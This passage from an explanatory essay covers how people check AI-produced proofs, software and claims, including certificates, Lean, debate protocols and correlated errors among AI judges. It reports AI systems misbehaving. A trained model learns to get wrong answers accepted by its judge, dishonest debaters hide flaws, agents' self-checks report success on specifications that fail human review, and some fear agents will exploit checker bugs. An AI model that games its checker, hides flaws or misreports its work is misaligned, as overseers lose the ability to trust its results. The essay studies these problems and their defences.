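No choice of $x$ and $y$ satisfies all four. Here people could try all four combinations, but with 100 variables there would be about $10^{30}$. The certificate instead adds two steps, each with a hint that lists which earlier lines to use and in what order:

5. *$x$ is true* (hint: 1, 2). Suppose $x$ is false. Then $y$ must be true to satisfy line 1, but that breaks line 2. So $x$ is true.
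6. *Contradiction* (hint: 5, 3, 4). By line 5, $x$ is true. Then $y$ must be true to satisfy line 3, but that breaks line 4. So there is no solution.

The producer may have searched for a long time to find these steps, but the checker only follows the hints and does no searching. It can therefore be a short program, which is much easier to prove correct. The certificates can be very large, though, up to 4.6 gigabytes in Philipp's tests.

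The same method can show that a program never does something. Verus, a tool for checking programs, compares a program with its specification and produces a series of logical formulas. Roughly speaking, each formula describes a way in which the program could break its specification. A *solver* called z3 then looks for values that satisfy each formula. If it finds any, the check fails and people can examine them. If z3 reports that no values satisfy any of the formulas, Verus accepts the program.

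That last answer is the valuable one because it means that no input makes the program break its specification. But it gives people nothing to examine, so without a certificate they have to trust z3, a large program in which researchers have found dozens of errors that could make it report a false result.

### A system in which AI writes everything

Philipp, who works for the German security company secunet, had AI agents build a system that produces and checks such certificates. The agents, mostly copies of Claude Opus 5.5, modified z3 so that it writes a certificate whenever it reports that a formula has no solution. They also wrote the checkers and proofs that the checkers accept only valid certificates. The code and proofs came to more than 130,000 lines, and no person reviewed any of them.

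A person decides what the system should do and checks that each specification matches what they meant. The agents that write the code are not allowed to change the specification afterwards. Most kinds of certificate have two checkers, one slow and one fast, written by separate agents in different programming languages. Each result comes with a list of everything that people still have to trust.

The system certified all 3,726 formulas that Verus produced for 20 pieces of software, on a laptop and in about the time Verus had needed to verify them. Three of the 20 were the fast checkers themselves, so people no longer have to rely on z3 for the correctness of those checkers. The other 17 were small examples, all from Philipp's work or his agents'. The result therefore doesn't show how well the system would handle other people's software, as Philipp acknowledges.

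The work also exposed errors in tools that other researchers rely on. Three existing proof checkers accepted proofs of false claims. Four solvers sometimes reported that a problem had no solution when it had one. A fifth solver produced a valid proof about a different problem from the one it was given, so a checker must also confirm that a proof is about the right problem. Philipp reported most of the errors in November 2026, and the maintainers of two of the solvers fixed several within days.

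The specifications were harder to get right. The specification of Verus's internal language went through six reviews before Philipp accepted it. It failed four, although the agents' own checks had reported complete success each time. When Philipp's team planted faults, the verified checkers rejected every false certificate, but some faults got through the ordinary software that enforced the system's rules. The team then repaired that software.

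Philipp considers specifications the main remaining risk. If a specification permits something harmful, a program that does it will pass every automatic check. The agents write these too, so the person who reviews a specification has to notice what is missing from it. The reviewing agents help, but nearly all are copies of the same model and may overlook the same things.

### The Riemann hypothesis

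The most impressive machine-checked proof so far is of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the zeta function, $\zeta$, which is closely connected with how prime numbers are distributed. The hypothesis is that

$$\text{if } \zeta(s) = 0, \text{ then the real part of } s \text{ is } \tfrac{1}{2}$$

for every complex number $s$ except 1, where the function is undefined, and the negative even numbers, where it is known to be zero.

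On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof he had found with Claude. It consisted of about 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files. Someone who read one line a second for eight hours a day would need about 590 days to finish it, and would probably not understand much.

The next day, the people who maintain Lean and Mathlib, its main library of mathematics, certified that the proof was correct. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) gives four reasons. The first is that the statement itself is right. Alpöge used the version in Mathlib, a single line that rests on definitions experts had already examined. Loeffler and Stoll had described it 16 months earlier in a journal article, *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025), so neither Alpöge nor Claude could have adjusted it to suit the proof.

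The second reason is that dozens of people ran the files through Lean without errors and got the same exported proof. Next, two separate programs confirmed that the theorem Alpöge had proved was exactly the one in Mathlib. Finally, several checkers written by different programmers accepted every step. These checkers worked from the exported proof, which is only data, so any malicious code in the original files could not have interfered with them.

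These checks were surprisingly quick. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports 28 minutes for one checker and just over three minutes for another, both on powerful computers. Older versions of two checkers could not process part of the proof and correctly gave no verdict.

Mathematicians therefore knew that the hypothesis was true before any of them could explain why. Michael Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ran his own checks and began a guide for human readers with help from several AI models. By 22 November the guide was 265 pages long and still relied on 13 assumptions that it did not prove. Three days later there was a shortened Lean proof, which Rubinstein also checked. It had about 76,000 lines, less than 0.5% of the original length. Much of the original's length was evidently unnecessary,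 so a solution that nobody can read at first may become readable within a week.

The proof shows that people can sometimes vouch for a solution they could neither find nor follow. But it is an unusually favourable case, because a theorem has no side effects to check for once people know it is true. A drug or a program also has to be safe, and someone has to define what "safe" means before anyone can prove that it is.

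### What people still have to read

OpenAI's October 2026 release, which included the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, contained 722 manuscripts. About 45% of them came with some Lean code, according to Xena's blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). The three manuscripts that OpenAI withdrew because of a sign error had no Lean code.

We can't infer much from the withdrawals about how often manuscripts in each group contain errors. More than half of the manuscripts had no code, and all three withdrawals had the same cause, so the pattern could easily have arisen by chance. A better reason to trust the manuscripts with code is that Lean would have rejected a proof in which a wrong sign made a step invalid, though this applies only to what the code proves.

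For about 38 of the 290 theorems that came with code, the code does not state the manuscript's main result. One manuscript offers a proof of Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary that appears partway through. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise, but a reader who knew only that the manuscript came with Lean code could easily have assumed that Lean had checked the main theorem.

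Even a short statement can be wrong. Xena gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem:

$$a^n + b^n \neq c^n \quad \text{for all natural numbers } a, b, c, n \text{ with } n \ge 3.$$

In Lean, the natural numbers include 0. Since $0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3$, the statement is false. Lean will accept it as a properly written statement but reject any attempt to prove it. A mistake that makes the statement too weak is more dangerous. If someone accidentally limited $a$, $b$ and $c$ to numbers from 1 to 100, Lean would accept a proof of a much weaker theorem.

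A reader who knows Lean can spot the problem with zero in seconds. Other statements depend on much longer definitions. A recent Lean version of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, needs more than 10,000 lines beyond Mathlib. The company Axiom has proved the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of symmetry. About 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions determine what that theorem means, and when the Xena post was written, its author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully.

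Xena treats the fact that the proof works as the strongest evidence that Axiom's definitions are right. This is reasonable for honest mistakes, because a wrong definition would often make the theorem false and so impossible to prove. The evidence is weaker if the producer wrote the definitions and had a reason to make the theorem easier.

A simple precaution is for people to write the statement before they see the proof. A program called Comparator can then check whether the solution answers the original request. In *Machine-Checked Mathematics in the Age of AI*, Leonardo de Moura gives an example in which people ask for a number and a proof that it is greater than 37. They leave both blank, and the producer fills in 38 and a proof. If the people wanted a number in the thousands, they needed to ask for one, because 38 satisfies what they wrote.

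The explanation that comes with a formal proof may also be wrong. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) found that OpenAI's written proof about the equations for fluid flow did not correspond to its Lean version. An AI that translates a written proof into Lean may change the argument until Lean accepts it. Someone who only needs the theorem can ignore the difference, provided the formal statement is right. But an engineer who reuses a method from the written proof has no guarantee that the method works.

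### Who checks the checker

*Verifier Theory and Unverifiability* (Yampolskiy, 2016) raises a more general objection. A proof is only as reliable as the program or person that checks it, so that checker has to be checked too, and so on. According to the paper, the chain typically ends with one person, whose reasoning nobody can verify. More checking can make an error less likely but can never rule it out.

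The mathematician Benjamin Friedman makes a similar point about Lean in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026). He writes that he believes theorems Lean has verified, but that this is "basically an appeal to authority". He would not say that he knew one of OpenAI's results was true until he had studied it and convinced himself.

Supporters of machine-checked proof reply that the *trusted base*, everything that must work correctly for the result to mean anything, can be very small. Lean is a big program, but most of it only helps people write proofs. A much smaller part, the kernel, checks them. The checker for another system, MetaMath, is only about 300 lines long, so a programmer could read it in an afternoon. People can also run several checkers written by different programmers, so that an error in one is unlikely to matter.

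This defence failed in July 2026, when someone published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known unsolved problem about whole numbers. Both Lean's kernel and an older version of nanoda, an independent checker, accepted it, although it was wrong. Lean's creator explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) that the two programs had separate errors. Lean's developers had a fix for the kernel's error ready an hour after they received a report of it.

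The case persuaded some experts that extra checkers are worth little. Lawrence Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, compares them to a spare car that you tow everywhere and that won't start when you need it. He knows of no case in which an independent checker caught an error of this kind that the main one had missed. De Moura points out that nanoda's developers fixed their error a week before anyone reported Lean's, so people who use a second checker need to keep it up to date. Both have a point. Two checkers are better than one, but AI has become good at finding errors in them, and a false proof that gets past one checker may have been built to get past the other.

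Lean's developers have since proved a checker correct. De Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, describes con-leche, which Claude wrote under close supervision by the programmer Joachim Breitner. Con-leche comes with a proof that it can't accept a contradiction, provided that standard set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics, is consistent. Because con-leche's compiler might contain errors, Breitner also used AI to produce a version in another programming language, called con-ron, and to prove that it follows the same method.

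Lean's official kernel checked the proof that con-leche is correct, so a sceptic could still ask who checked the kernel. People also have to trust set theory, at least one compiler and the computer itself. But for a false proof of the Riemann hypothesis to have survived, several different programs would all have had to fail in ways that happened to let it through. Some people worry that AI agents will look for errors in a checker when they can't find a real proof. Breitner writes in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that he has not yet seen an agent try this with Lean unless somebody asked it to.

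Yampolskiy is right that nobody can reach complete certainty. But he cites an estimate that at least a third of mathematical publications contain errors, which suggests that human checking is much less reliable than checking by a group of small programs. For a machine-checked proof with a short statement, the remaining doubt is too small to affect most decisions. The regress is much less concerning than the possibility that people have asked for the wrong thing.

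### Proofs about the physical world

If a hostile AI can't prove a false theorem, people could demand a proof before they let it do anything dangerous. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, want to apply this rule to physical machines as well as software. Without a proof of safety, computer chips would not run a program, drones would not take off, and DNA synthesis machines, which make genetic material to order, would not operate. An AI that designs molecules would have to prove that each design was safe for humans.

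The idea extends *proof-carrying code*, which the computer scientist George Necula proposed in the 1990s. A program arrives with a proof that it follows certain rules, and the computer checks the proof before running it. The user doesn't need to know who wrote the program or why.

In 2024, David Dalrymple and colleagues, in a paper called "Towards Guaranteed Safe AI", set out what such a system would need. It has three parts:

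- a *world model*, which is a mathematical description of how the AI's actions affect the world
- a *safety specification*, which states which effects are acceptable
- a *verifier*, which produces a proof that the AI meets the specification if the world model is accurate

The guarantee can be a limit on risk instead of a promise that nothing will go wrong. In one example, the proof would show that the risk of someone using a DNA sequence for harm stays below a chosen limit.

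Zac Hatfield-Dodds (2024), in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, replies that this only moves the problem, because somebody then has to show that the world model is accurate. A short calculation supports him. Let $\varepsilon$ be the highest risk of harm that the proof allows if the model is adequate, and let $q$ be the probability that the model is wrong in a way that matters. Then

$$P(\text{harm}) \le \varepsilon + q.$$

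If $\varepsilon$ is one in a billion and $q$ is 1%, the overall limit is still about 1%. A better proof can reduce $\varepsilon$ but not $q$. To reduce $q$, people have to compare the model with the world, which for a drug means experiments and trials. Dalrymple and colleagues want the model to allow for uncertainty, including uncertainty that nobody can express as a probability. That would help, but somebody would still have to judge whether the allowance was large enough.

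Hatfield-Dodds maintains a popular tool for testing software and likes formal verification, but he thinks the proposal for DNA machines would require "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". In a long 2024 critique, Andrew Dickson noted that one of the most advanced cell simulations at the time covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, unusually simple cell. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, and a harmful effect may take years to appear. A perfect simulation would also have to start from an accurate description of the person, and mapping one cubic millimetre of human brain produced 1.4 petabytes of data.

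Dickson illustrates what formal methods can do with the computer that helped the Perseverance rover land on Mars in 2021. Engineers used these methods to show that the computer's design was free of certain internal errors. They did not prove that the rover would land safely, or even that a transistor would not fail during the descent. Engineers would also have to show that a physical machine matches the one in the proof, the same problem researchers face when they compare finished chips with their designs.

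Even with a perfect model of the body, people would still have to decide what to prove, and nobody has written a specification for "harmless". To prove that rentosertib is harmless, they would have to decide which changes in the liver count as damage, how much damage is acceptable in a patient who would otherwise die, and which other medicines to assume the patient might be taking.

In the discussion of Dickson's critique, a supporter of proof-carrying code argued that "harmless" is hard to specify even for software. People can prove that a program does what they want, but to prove that it never harms anything else, they would need to know how every program it might contact would respond, including when it triggers vulnerabilities that nobody has found. The comparison with zero-day exploits therefore also applies to those programs, because the specification would have to describe flaws in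 them that are unknown by definition.

### How the proponents respond

In his reply to Dickson, Omohundro agreed with most of the specific criticisms but thought they applied to systems not designed with proof in mind. He argued that nobody needs to verify arbitrary software, because people can build software whose safety is easy to prove. He also argued that physicists already know the laws that govern everyday matter, and that engineers have reliable models based on them.

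Other readers disputed the second point. One accepted that physicists know a great deal about the basic laws, but argued that nobody could use those laws alone to work out in detail how water freezes. Engineers use different approximations for different jobs and take measurements to find out which ones work. That is enough to build a safe bridge, but it doesn't provide the unbroken chain of reasoning that a proof requires.

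The first point is persuasive for things that people can design from scratch. A company can rewrite a program to make it easier to verify, or choose a simpler chip. But an AI-designed drug has to work in the human body, which nobody can redesign to be easier to reason about, so the first point offers little help in the case where people most need it.

When another reader asked Omohundro whether he could prove that a system like a human brain would always act safely, he answered that he was focusing on protecting infrastructure against attacks by AI. For instance, he wants proofs that software has no security holes and that hardware doesn't leak secrets. This goal is much more modest and much more realistic than proving that a molecule is safe for humans.

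Adam Chlipala, who writes the newsletter Structure and Guarantees, gives a good reason to think that proofs about software can exclude many attacks that nobody has thought of. One of the worst kinds of attack lets an outsider run code of their choosing on someone else's computer. Chlipala argues that a specification doesn't need to list all the ways to do this, which would be hopeless because there are many and attackers keep inventing new ones.

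Suppose the owner of an online service that adds positive numbers has proved only that its output is always positive. An attacker who could run any code on the service could make it output zero. The proof covers everything that could happen to the service, so it rules out any such attack, even though the specification does not mention attacks. The same reasoning works for any specification that forbids at least one thing such an attacker could otherwise make the program do.

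This directly addresses the worry about zero-days, because the defender doesn't have to know what the attack looks like. But the proof must describe the real system accurately, and it excludes only attacks that give someone enough control to break the specification. A service with that weak specification could still output the wrong positive number. A stronger specification that defines each sum exactly would exclude that too.

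The argument is also mainly about outsiders who take over an honest program. If people distrust the producer, they need a specification that is strict about everything they care about, since proving one property doesn't establish the others. Chlipala acknowledges that people sometimes forget to specify something important, such as a program's response time, which can reveal secrets. He also expects a superintelligence to have so much freedom to act that no short specification could cover what it does.

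### Where this work stands

Formal proofs take much less time to produce than they did when the dispute began. Thomas Hales (2026) recalls in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 years of human work. In September 2026, Anthropic announced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that its AI had produced in 11 days. It was 13 million lines long, compared with about 500,000 for the Kepler proof.

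AI can also write programs together with proofs that they meet their specifications. In *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2025) reported success rates of 82% in the programming language Dafny, 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean. Those figures are a year old, and the rates are probably higher now. Failures are less serious than in ordinary programming, because the checker rejects a program whose proof doesn't work. Tegmark's team was using the approach to verify Signal, a private messaging app.

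Tegmark now proposes using powerful neural networks to discover new methods and write them as ordinary programs with proofs. People would run these programs instead of the networks, which are far too large and messy to verify. Hatfield-Dodds had already objected in 2024 that ordinary programs won't match neural networks at what the networks do best. If he is right, companies that insist on proofs will lose business to those that don't, at least for some kinds of work.

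In 2024, Omohundro mentioned that several experts expected AI to prove theorems as well as people with PhDs by 2026. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis went well beyond that level. Dickson expected AI to help with proofs, but much less with describing the world and deciding what to prove. So far he seems to have been right, since the main successes are in mathematics and software, where people can state exactly what they want.

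In *'Trust but verify'; or, 'the correctness ratchet'*, Niko Matsakis (2026), who works on software at Amazon, doubts that programmers will write precise mathematical specifications by hand, even for fairly simple requirements. He expects them to describe roughly what they want and let an AI fill in the details. A proof can then show that the program matches the AI's version of the request, but someone still has to check that version. Proofs also take time, and he thinks people won't bother with one if it is more trouble than the mistake it would prevent.

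Some requirements may never have a mathematical form. One of Matsakis's examples is the requirement that a warning appear "in a prominent fashion" on every relevant form. For requirements like this, he has an AI agent judge whether the program complies, explain its reasoning, and list the evidence it used. An ordinary program can confirm that the evidence exists and has not changed, but it can't assess the reasoning, so he relies on other AI agents to review that later.

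## Using AI to check AI

*Business leaders are using AI to cross-check AI outputs* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that British business leaders, like Matsakis, ask one AI to review another's work. Yet 56% of those surveyed had made a major decision based on an AI's insight that later turned out to be wrong or misleading. The second AI may be no more reliable than the first, but computer scientists have known since the 1980s that a weak checker can sometimes test a much stronger party without trusting it.

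### Are these two graphs different?

In this example, a graph is a set of numbered points with lines between some of them. Two graphs are the same if someone can renumber the points of one so that its lines match the other's. Six points in a ring and six points in two separate triangles both have six lines, with two meeting at every point, but they are different graphs because only the ring is in one piece. With thousands of points, a difference may be very hard to find.

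If two graphs are the same, the right renumbering is short evidence of it. If they are different, nobody knows whether short evidence always exists. *Proofs that yield nothing but their validity* (1991) notes that there was previously no efficient way to prove such a difference. A conversation can do it, though. Rao (2023), in *Lecture 16*, sets out the steps for a checker and a *prover*, the party that claims the graphs are different:

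1. The checker secretly picks one of the two graphs at random.
2. The checker renumbers its points at random and shows the result to the prover.
3. The prover has to identify which graph it came from.
4. The checker accepts the answer if it is right.

If the graphs really are different, a capable prover gets this right every time. If they are the same, the scrambled graph could equally well have come from either, so even a superintelligent prover can only guess. It has a one in two chance of passing each round, and its chance of passing 20 rounds is

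$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{20} = \frac{1}{1{,}048{,}576}.$$

The checker only has to make random choices and shuffle numbers. It doesn't need to know how the prover tells the graphs apart, but its choice in step 1 must stay secret, because a prover who knew that choice could pass every round. Rao explains that if the checker's questions were predictable, the prover could write out the whole conversation in advance, and the exchange would be no more useful than ordinary short evidence. With random questions, a weak checker can confirm the answer to any problem that a computer could solve with a reasonable amount of memory, even if solving it would take far too long.

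This works because "these two graphs are different" is an exact claim. If the graphs were simplified diagrams of two molecules, the test could show that the diagrams differ, but not what either molecule does in the body. "Harmless" is too vague to test this way, just as it is too vague to prove formally.

### Debate

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed a looser version of the same idea, for questions that people have to judge. Two AIs argue for opposite answers, and a person decides which one won. The person doesn't have to understand the whole subject, because the debaters narrow their disagreement to something simple.

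*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a large change to a program. One AI writes the code and a second reviews it for flaws. The reviewer argues that a certain function gives the wrong result for a certain input. The first AI defends the function step by step, and the reviewer disputes one step, which uses code from a shared library. The first AI cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer replies that the documentation is for a different version from the one in use. A person can settle the argument by looking up the version number, without reading the rest of the code.

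If each round of debate halves the part of an argument in dispute, 20 rounds are enough to narrow a million steps to one. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proved that a judge with limited abilities could in principle decide extremely hard questions this way, but their proof assumed debaters with unlimited computing power.

Debate looks promising for hidden functions because a critic needs to find only one harmful case. If people can confirm that case themselves, they don't need to trust the critic. They do need to trust it when it reports nothing, because it may have missed the problem or hidden it.

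### Flaws that neither side can locate

In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano tested debate with people as both judges and debaters. They found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. They called this the *obfuscated arguments* problem and had no solution for it.

For example, suppose a 600-digit number is the product of two large primes that neither debater knows. A standard test quickly shows that the number is not prime, without revealing its factors. A dishonest debater claims that it is prime anyway, divides the possible factors up to its square root into ten ranges, and claims for each range that it contains no factor. Both debaters know that one of these ten claims must be false, but neither can tell which.

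The honest debater has to pick one range to challenge, with about a one in ten chance of picking the right one. The dishonest debater then divides that range into ten, and the process repeats. After five rounds, the honest debater has about one chance in 100,000 of having picked the right range every time. The judge will probably end up looking at a small range that contains no factor and decide for the wrong side.

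For this question, the judge could run the standard test. But a complicated design may have no such test, and a debate about a flawed design could look the same as one about a sound design. One remedy is to make the producer write out the full argument in steps that people can check. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that this argument can be far too long to produce, even when the AI's own reasoning is short.

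### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues try to solve the problem by changing the critic's job. The prover still breaks its claim into smaller ones, but the critic, now called the estimator, only has to estimate how likely each one is to be true instead of finding the false one. The prover then picks an estimate and disputes it as too high or too low. They repeat this with smaller and smaller claims until a person can judge one directly. The prover gains if it was right about the direction of the estimator's error, and gains more if the error was large.

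Suppose one of ten claims is false and neither side knows which. The estimator gives each a 10% chance of being false. The prover will probably pick a true one, so the estimate is off by only ten percentage points. If the prover repeats the trick in the next round, the error shrinks to about one point. The prover therefore gains little from an argument that would have won an ordinary debate.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, with this method, a dishonest prover cannot win on average against a good estimator, which needs only somewhat more computing power than the prover. They also prove that an honest prover can win if it can answer all the smaller questions and its argument is *stable*, meaning that small doubts about the parts add up to only a small doubt about the whole. Both results assume that the person's final judgement is correct.

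They give the example of a claim that most published studies find a drug effective. If two-thirds of the studies do, the claim holds even if a sixth of all the studies are flawed. More exactly, an argument has stability $\rho$ if, whenever each part has at most an $\varepsilon$ chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a $\rho\,\varepsilon$ chance of being wrong. For the drug studies, $\rho$ is 4.

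The requirement is much harder to meet when a conclusion depends on every part being true. If a program has 1,000 parts and each has a 0.1% chance of containing a harmful function, the chance that at least one does could be as high as 100%. That is 1,000 times the chance for any one part, so $\rho$ is 1,000. The claim that a program works can often rest on overlapping evidence, but the claim that it does nothing else harmful naturally depends on every part.

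Splitting the argument into many small stages doesn't avoid the difficulty. The honest prover's guaranteed average reward is

$$\frac{1}{\rho^{\,d+1}},$$

where $d$ is the number of times the argument is split and the most anyone can win in the last round is 1. For an argument with a million steps, split in half 20 times, $\rho$ is 2 because both halves must be right. The guarantee is then about one in two million, which is too small to be much use in training. The method errs on the side of rejecting solutions, so it would protect people from bad ones but could also reject many that are safe.

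The first version of the paper defined stability incorrectly, which caused an error in its main theorem. Three of the authors found the error, and the July 2026 version corrects it.

Many practical questions also don't break down into parts that people can judge correctly. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of judging how much an experiment on one AI model reveals about a different model. Experts may disagree about that however narrowly the debaters frame it. Debate also usually depends on a conclusion following logically from its parts, but a safety case has to combine uncertain pieces of evidence that may all share a mistaken assumption. Bowkis and colleagues think existing methods don't handle this well.

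### Do debates help people?

OpenAI published early work on AI critics in 2022 and 2024. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reviews this work and reports that AI-written criticism helped people find flaws in summaries and code, though the critics also described problems that did not exist. Larger models were better critics, but their own work was harder to criticise.

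OpenAI researchers took a different approach, also in 2024, and trained a model to write solutions that a smaller model could check. This made its reasoning easier to follow. But Elasky and colleagues note that the training was meant to produce clear reasoning rather than true conclusions, and that a solution can be easy to follow and still be wrong.

More recently, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) compared debate with a single AI adviser in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They recruited 507 people for several experiments on unfamiliar scientific and technological topics, such as the risks of mirror life. Each person chose between two statements, one true and one false. Some then read a debate in which two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended one statement each, in three turns of up to 100 words. Others questioned a single copy, which argued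 for the true statement in some sessions and the false one in others. Everyone then chose again.

Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. With a single adviser, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change small enough to be chance. Debate seems to have helped, but 57.6% is not high when guessing would give 50%. The debate group also started below 50%, so part of its improvement could have come from people who gave up a mistaken belief without learning which answer was right.

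Judges who felt sure after a debate were more often right. Carro and colleagues combined two of the experiments and found that judges who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100 were right 75% of the time, but only 28% of judgements were that confident. Combining votes also helped. The majority view of small groups was right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it, while letting people discuss the debate brought no further improvement.

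*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) found a similar result with claims about COVID-19. It also found that when a single adviser argued against what judges already believed, the accuracy of judges with mainstream scientific views fell from 65.5% to 52.6%.

These debaters argued about facts that somebody already knew. In a debate about a new molecule, both sides might lack the crucial fact, and the judge would have to order an experiment. A critic could still help by suggesting which experiment to run. For example, if a critic warned that rentosertib resembles another drug that harmed the heart, doctors could scan patients' hearts.

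### AI judges

People can't judge millions of debates, so developers would like AIs to judge them. Carro and colleagues repeated their experiments with AI judges weaker than the debaters and got mixed results. With no beliefs planted in advance, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4%, but the accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Using seven AI judges instead of three didn't significantly improve the results.

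Elasky and colleagues studied when a critic helps a weaker model judge a stronger model's answers. They used 976 programming problems and 120 visual puzzles, all with answers that a computer could check. The stronger model proposed an answer and argued for it, and the weaker model judged it with or without hearing from a critic. In three of five pairs of models, the critic reduced the share of wrong answers that the judge accepted by 7.3 to 10 percentage points, with little change in how many right answers the judge rejected. In the other two pairs, the critic made no clear difference.

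In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge checked the critic's points. In the other two, the critic was about as good as the judge, and the judge did much less checking of its own when it was given a criticism. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but a developer could easily test both conditions before relying on a critic. Letting the two sides reply to each other made no measurable difference, so a single round of criticism may be enough for problems like these.

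Training is a harder test, because the producer can learn what the judge fails to notice. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained a model on mathematics problems and rewarded it when a weaker model accepted its solutions. They used the correct answers only to measure accuracy. The model soon learned to get wrong answers accepted, so its rewards rose while its accuracy fell.

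The team then had the same model also act as a critic, rewarded when the judge rejected a solution. With the critic, the judge's reliability held roughly steady for much longer, and the model kept its accuracy. At its best, the model solved 74.7% of new problems, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when the team used the correct answers for training. The gain is small, but the stability matters more, because without an answer key nobody would know when to stop training.

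The critic could write at most 150 words, even in the longest version. In early runs without a limit, it wrote longer and longer criticisms and won almost every time, which means the judge was rejecting good solutions along with bad ones. Kenton and colleagues think fooling the judge is probably the normal result of debate training unless developers restrict the players. They also point out that a short limit can stop a critic from explaining a real flaw properly.

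### When the checker is the weak point

FAR.AI, a non-profit research group, made a general version of this objection in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023). Most plans for making a powerful AI safe use other AIs to help train or check it. Those plans may fail if the powerful AI can exploit weaknesses in the AIs that help train or check it.

Greater ability doesn't necessarily remove such weaknesses. FAR.AI studied KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go better than any person. It trained an opponent with less than 14% of the computing power used for KataGo, and this opponent won 97% of its games against a superhuman version. KataGo was excellent against ordinary opponents but had weaknesses that a specialised one could find. In 2023, FAR.AI's subjective guess was that this kind of problem had a 20% chance of being solved before AI transforms society.

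According to the essay, the danger is greatest when a checker's verdicts also train the producer, because the producer gets many chances to learn what gets past the checker. A final check that isn't used in training is safer, since the producer can't learn to pass it by trial and error. So developers should keep some checkers out of training entirely. They would also have to avoid retraining the producer every time it failed the final check, or that check would gradually become part of the training.

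### Two checkers, one mistake

A second checker is most useful if it makes different mistakes from the first. Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the shares of false claims that two checkers wrongly accept, and let $r$ be the correlation between their errors. The share that both accept is

$$p_1p_2 + r\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

Suppose one checker accepts 10% of false claims and the other 5%. If their errors are independent, both will accept the same 0.5% of false claims. If their errors have a correlation of 0.25, that share rises to about 2.1%, roughly four times as high. At worst it is 5%, because the less accurate checker accepts every false claim that the other accepts and so adds nothing.

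Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, measured shared error in 15 open models and found an average correlation of about 0.25 between the models' answers. Reading the models' internal activity instead of their answers reduced the share of false claims that both models in a pair accepted from 13.3% to 9.1%. The share fell because the readings were more accurate, not because the errors were less alike.

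Pairing models from different developers did little to reduce the share of false claims that both models accepted. By one method of reading the models' activity, the share fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, although the correlation fell from 0.36 to 0.26. By another method, the share rose slightly. Someone choosing a second checker should therefore care more about its accuracy than about who made it.

Larger panels have the same weakness. With $n$ judges and an average correlation of $r$ between their errors, the panel is worth about

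$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\,r}$$

independent votes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families how pairs of sentences were related, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine models were worth about 2.2 votes. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only about 2.6. When all nine gave the same answer, it was right 90.9% of the time. If they had been independent, a unanimous answer would almost never have been wrong.

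The best single model in Kohli's study did about as well as the panel or better. In *SynthAVE* (2026), which used AI judges to check product descriptions, a panel of 21 judges was worth only about 2.6 votes but still beat every individual judge. Errors were more closely correlated between judges from the same family (0.53) than between judges from different families (0.34), so adding a judge from a new family helped more than adding one from a family already on the panel. A varied panel can therefore be worth using, but the number of judges is a poor guide to its reliability.

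AI forecasters are even more alike. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of three leading models on 568 questions had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among people. The problem may grow as models improve. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, and *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found the same for more accurate ones. People may therefore rely on AI checkers most when those checkers share the most blind spots.

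Gorbett and colleagues offer a partial way to detect shared errors without knowing the right answers. They give two models a pair of opposite claims, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that it is more than 72. If both models accept both claims, they must share an error. But if both accept only the false one, each model's answers are consistent, so the test misses the shared error.

### Planted errors and weaker checkers

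A more direct way to measure what checkers miss is to plant errors and count how many they find. Bowkis and colleagues propose this for AI-written research. One team would have an AI put errors into a collection of papers, and another would try to find them with AI help. The results would show which kinds of error get through and which review methods catch the most.

If reviewers find all of 300 planted errors, then by the rule of three their miss rate for errors of that kind is probably below 1%. As with planted payloads, their miss rate for real errors could be much higher. A poor result would still be useful, because a team that misses a third of the planted errors has no reason to be confident that it found the real ones.

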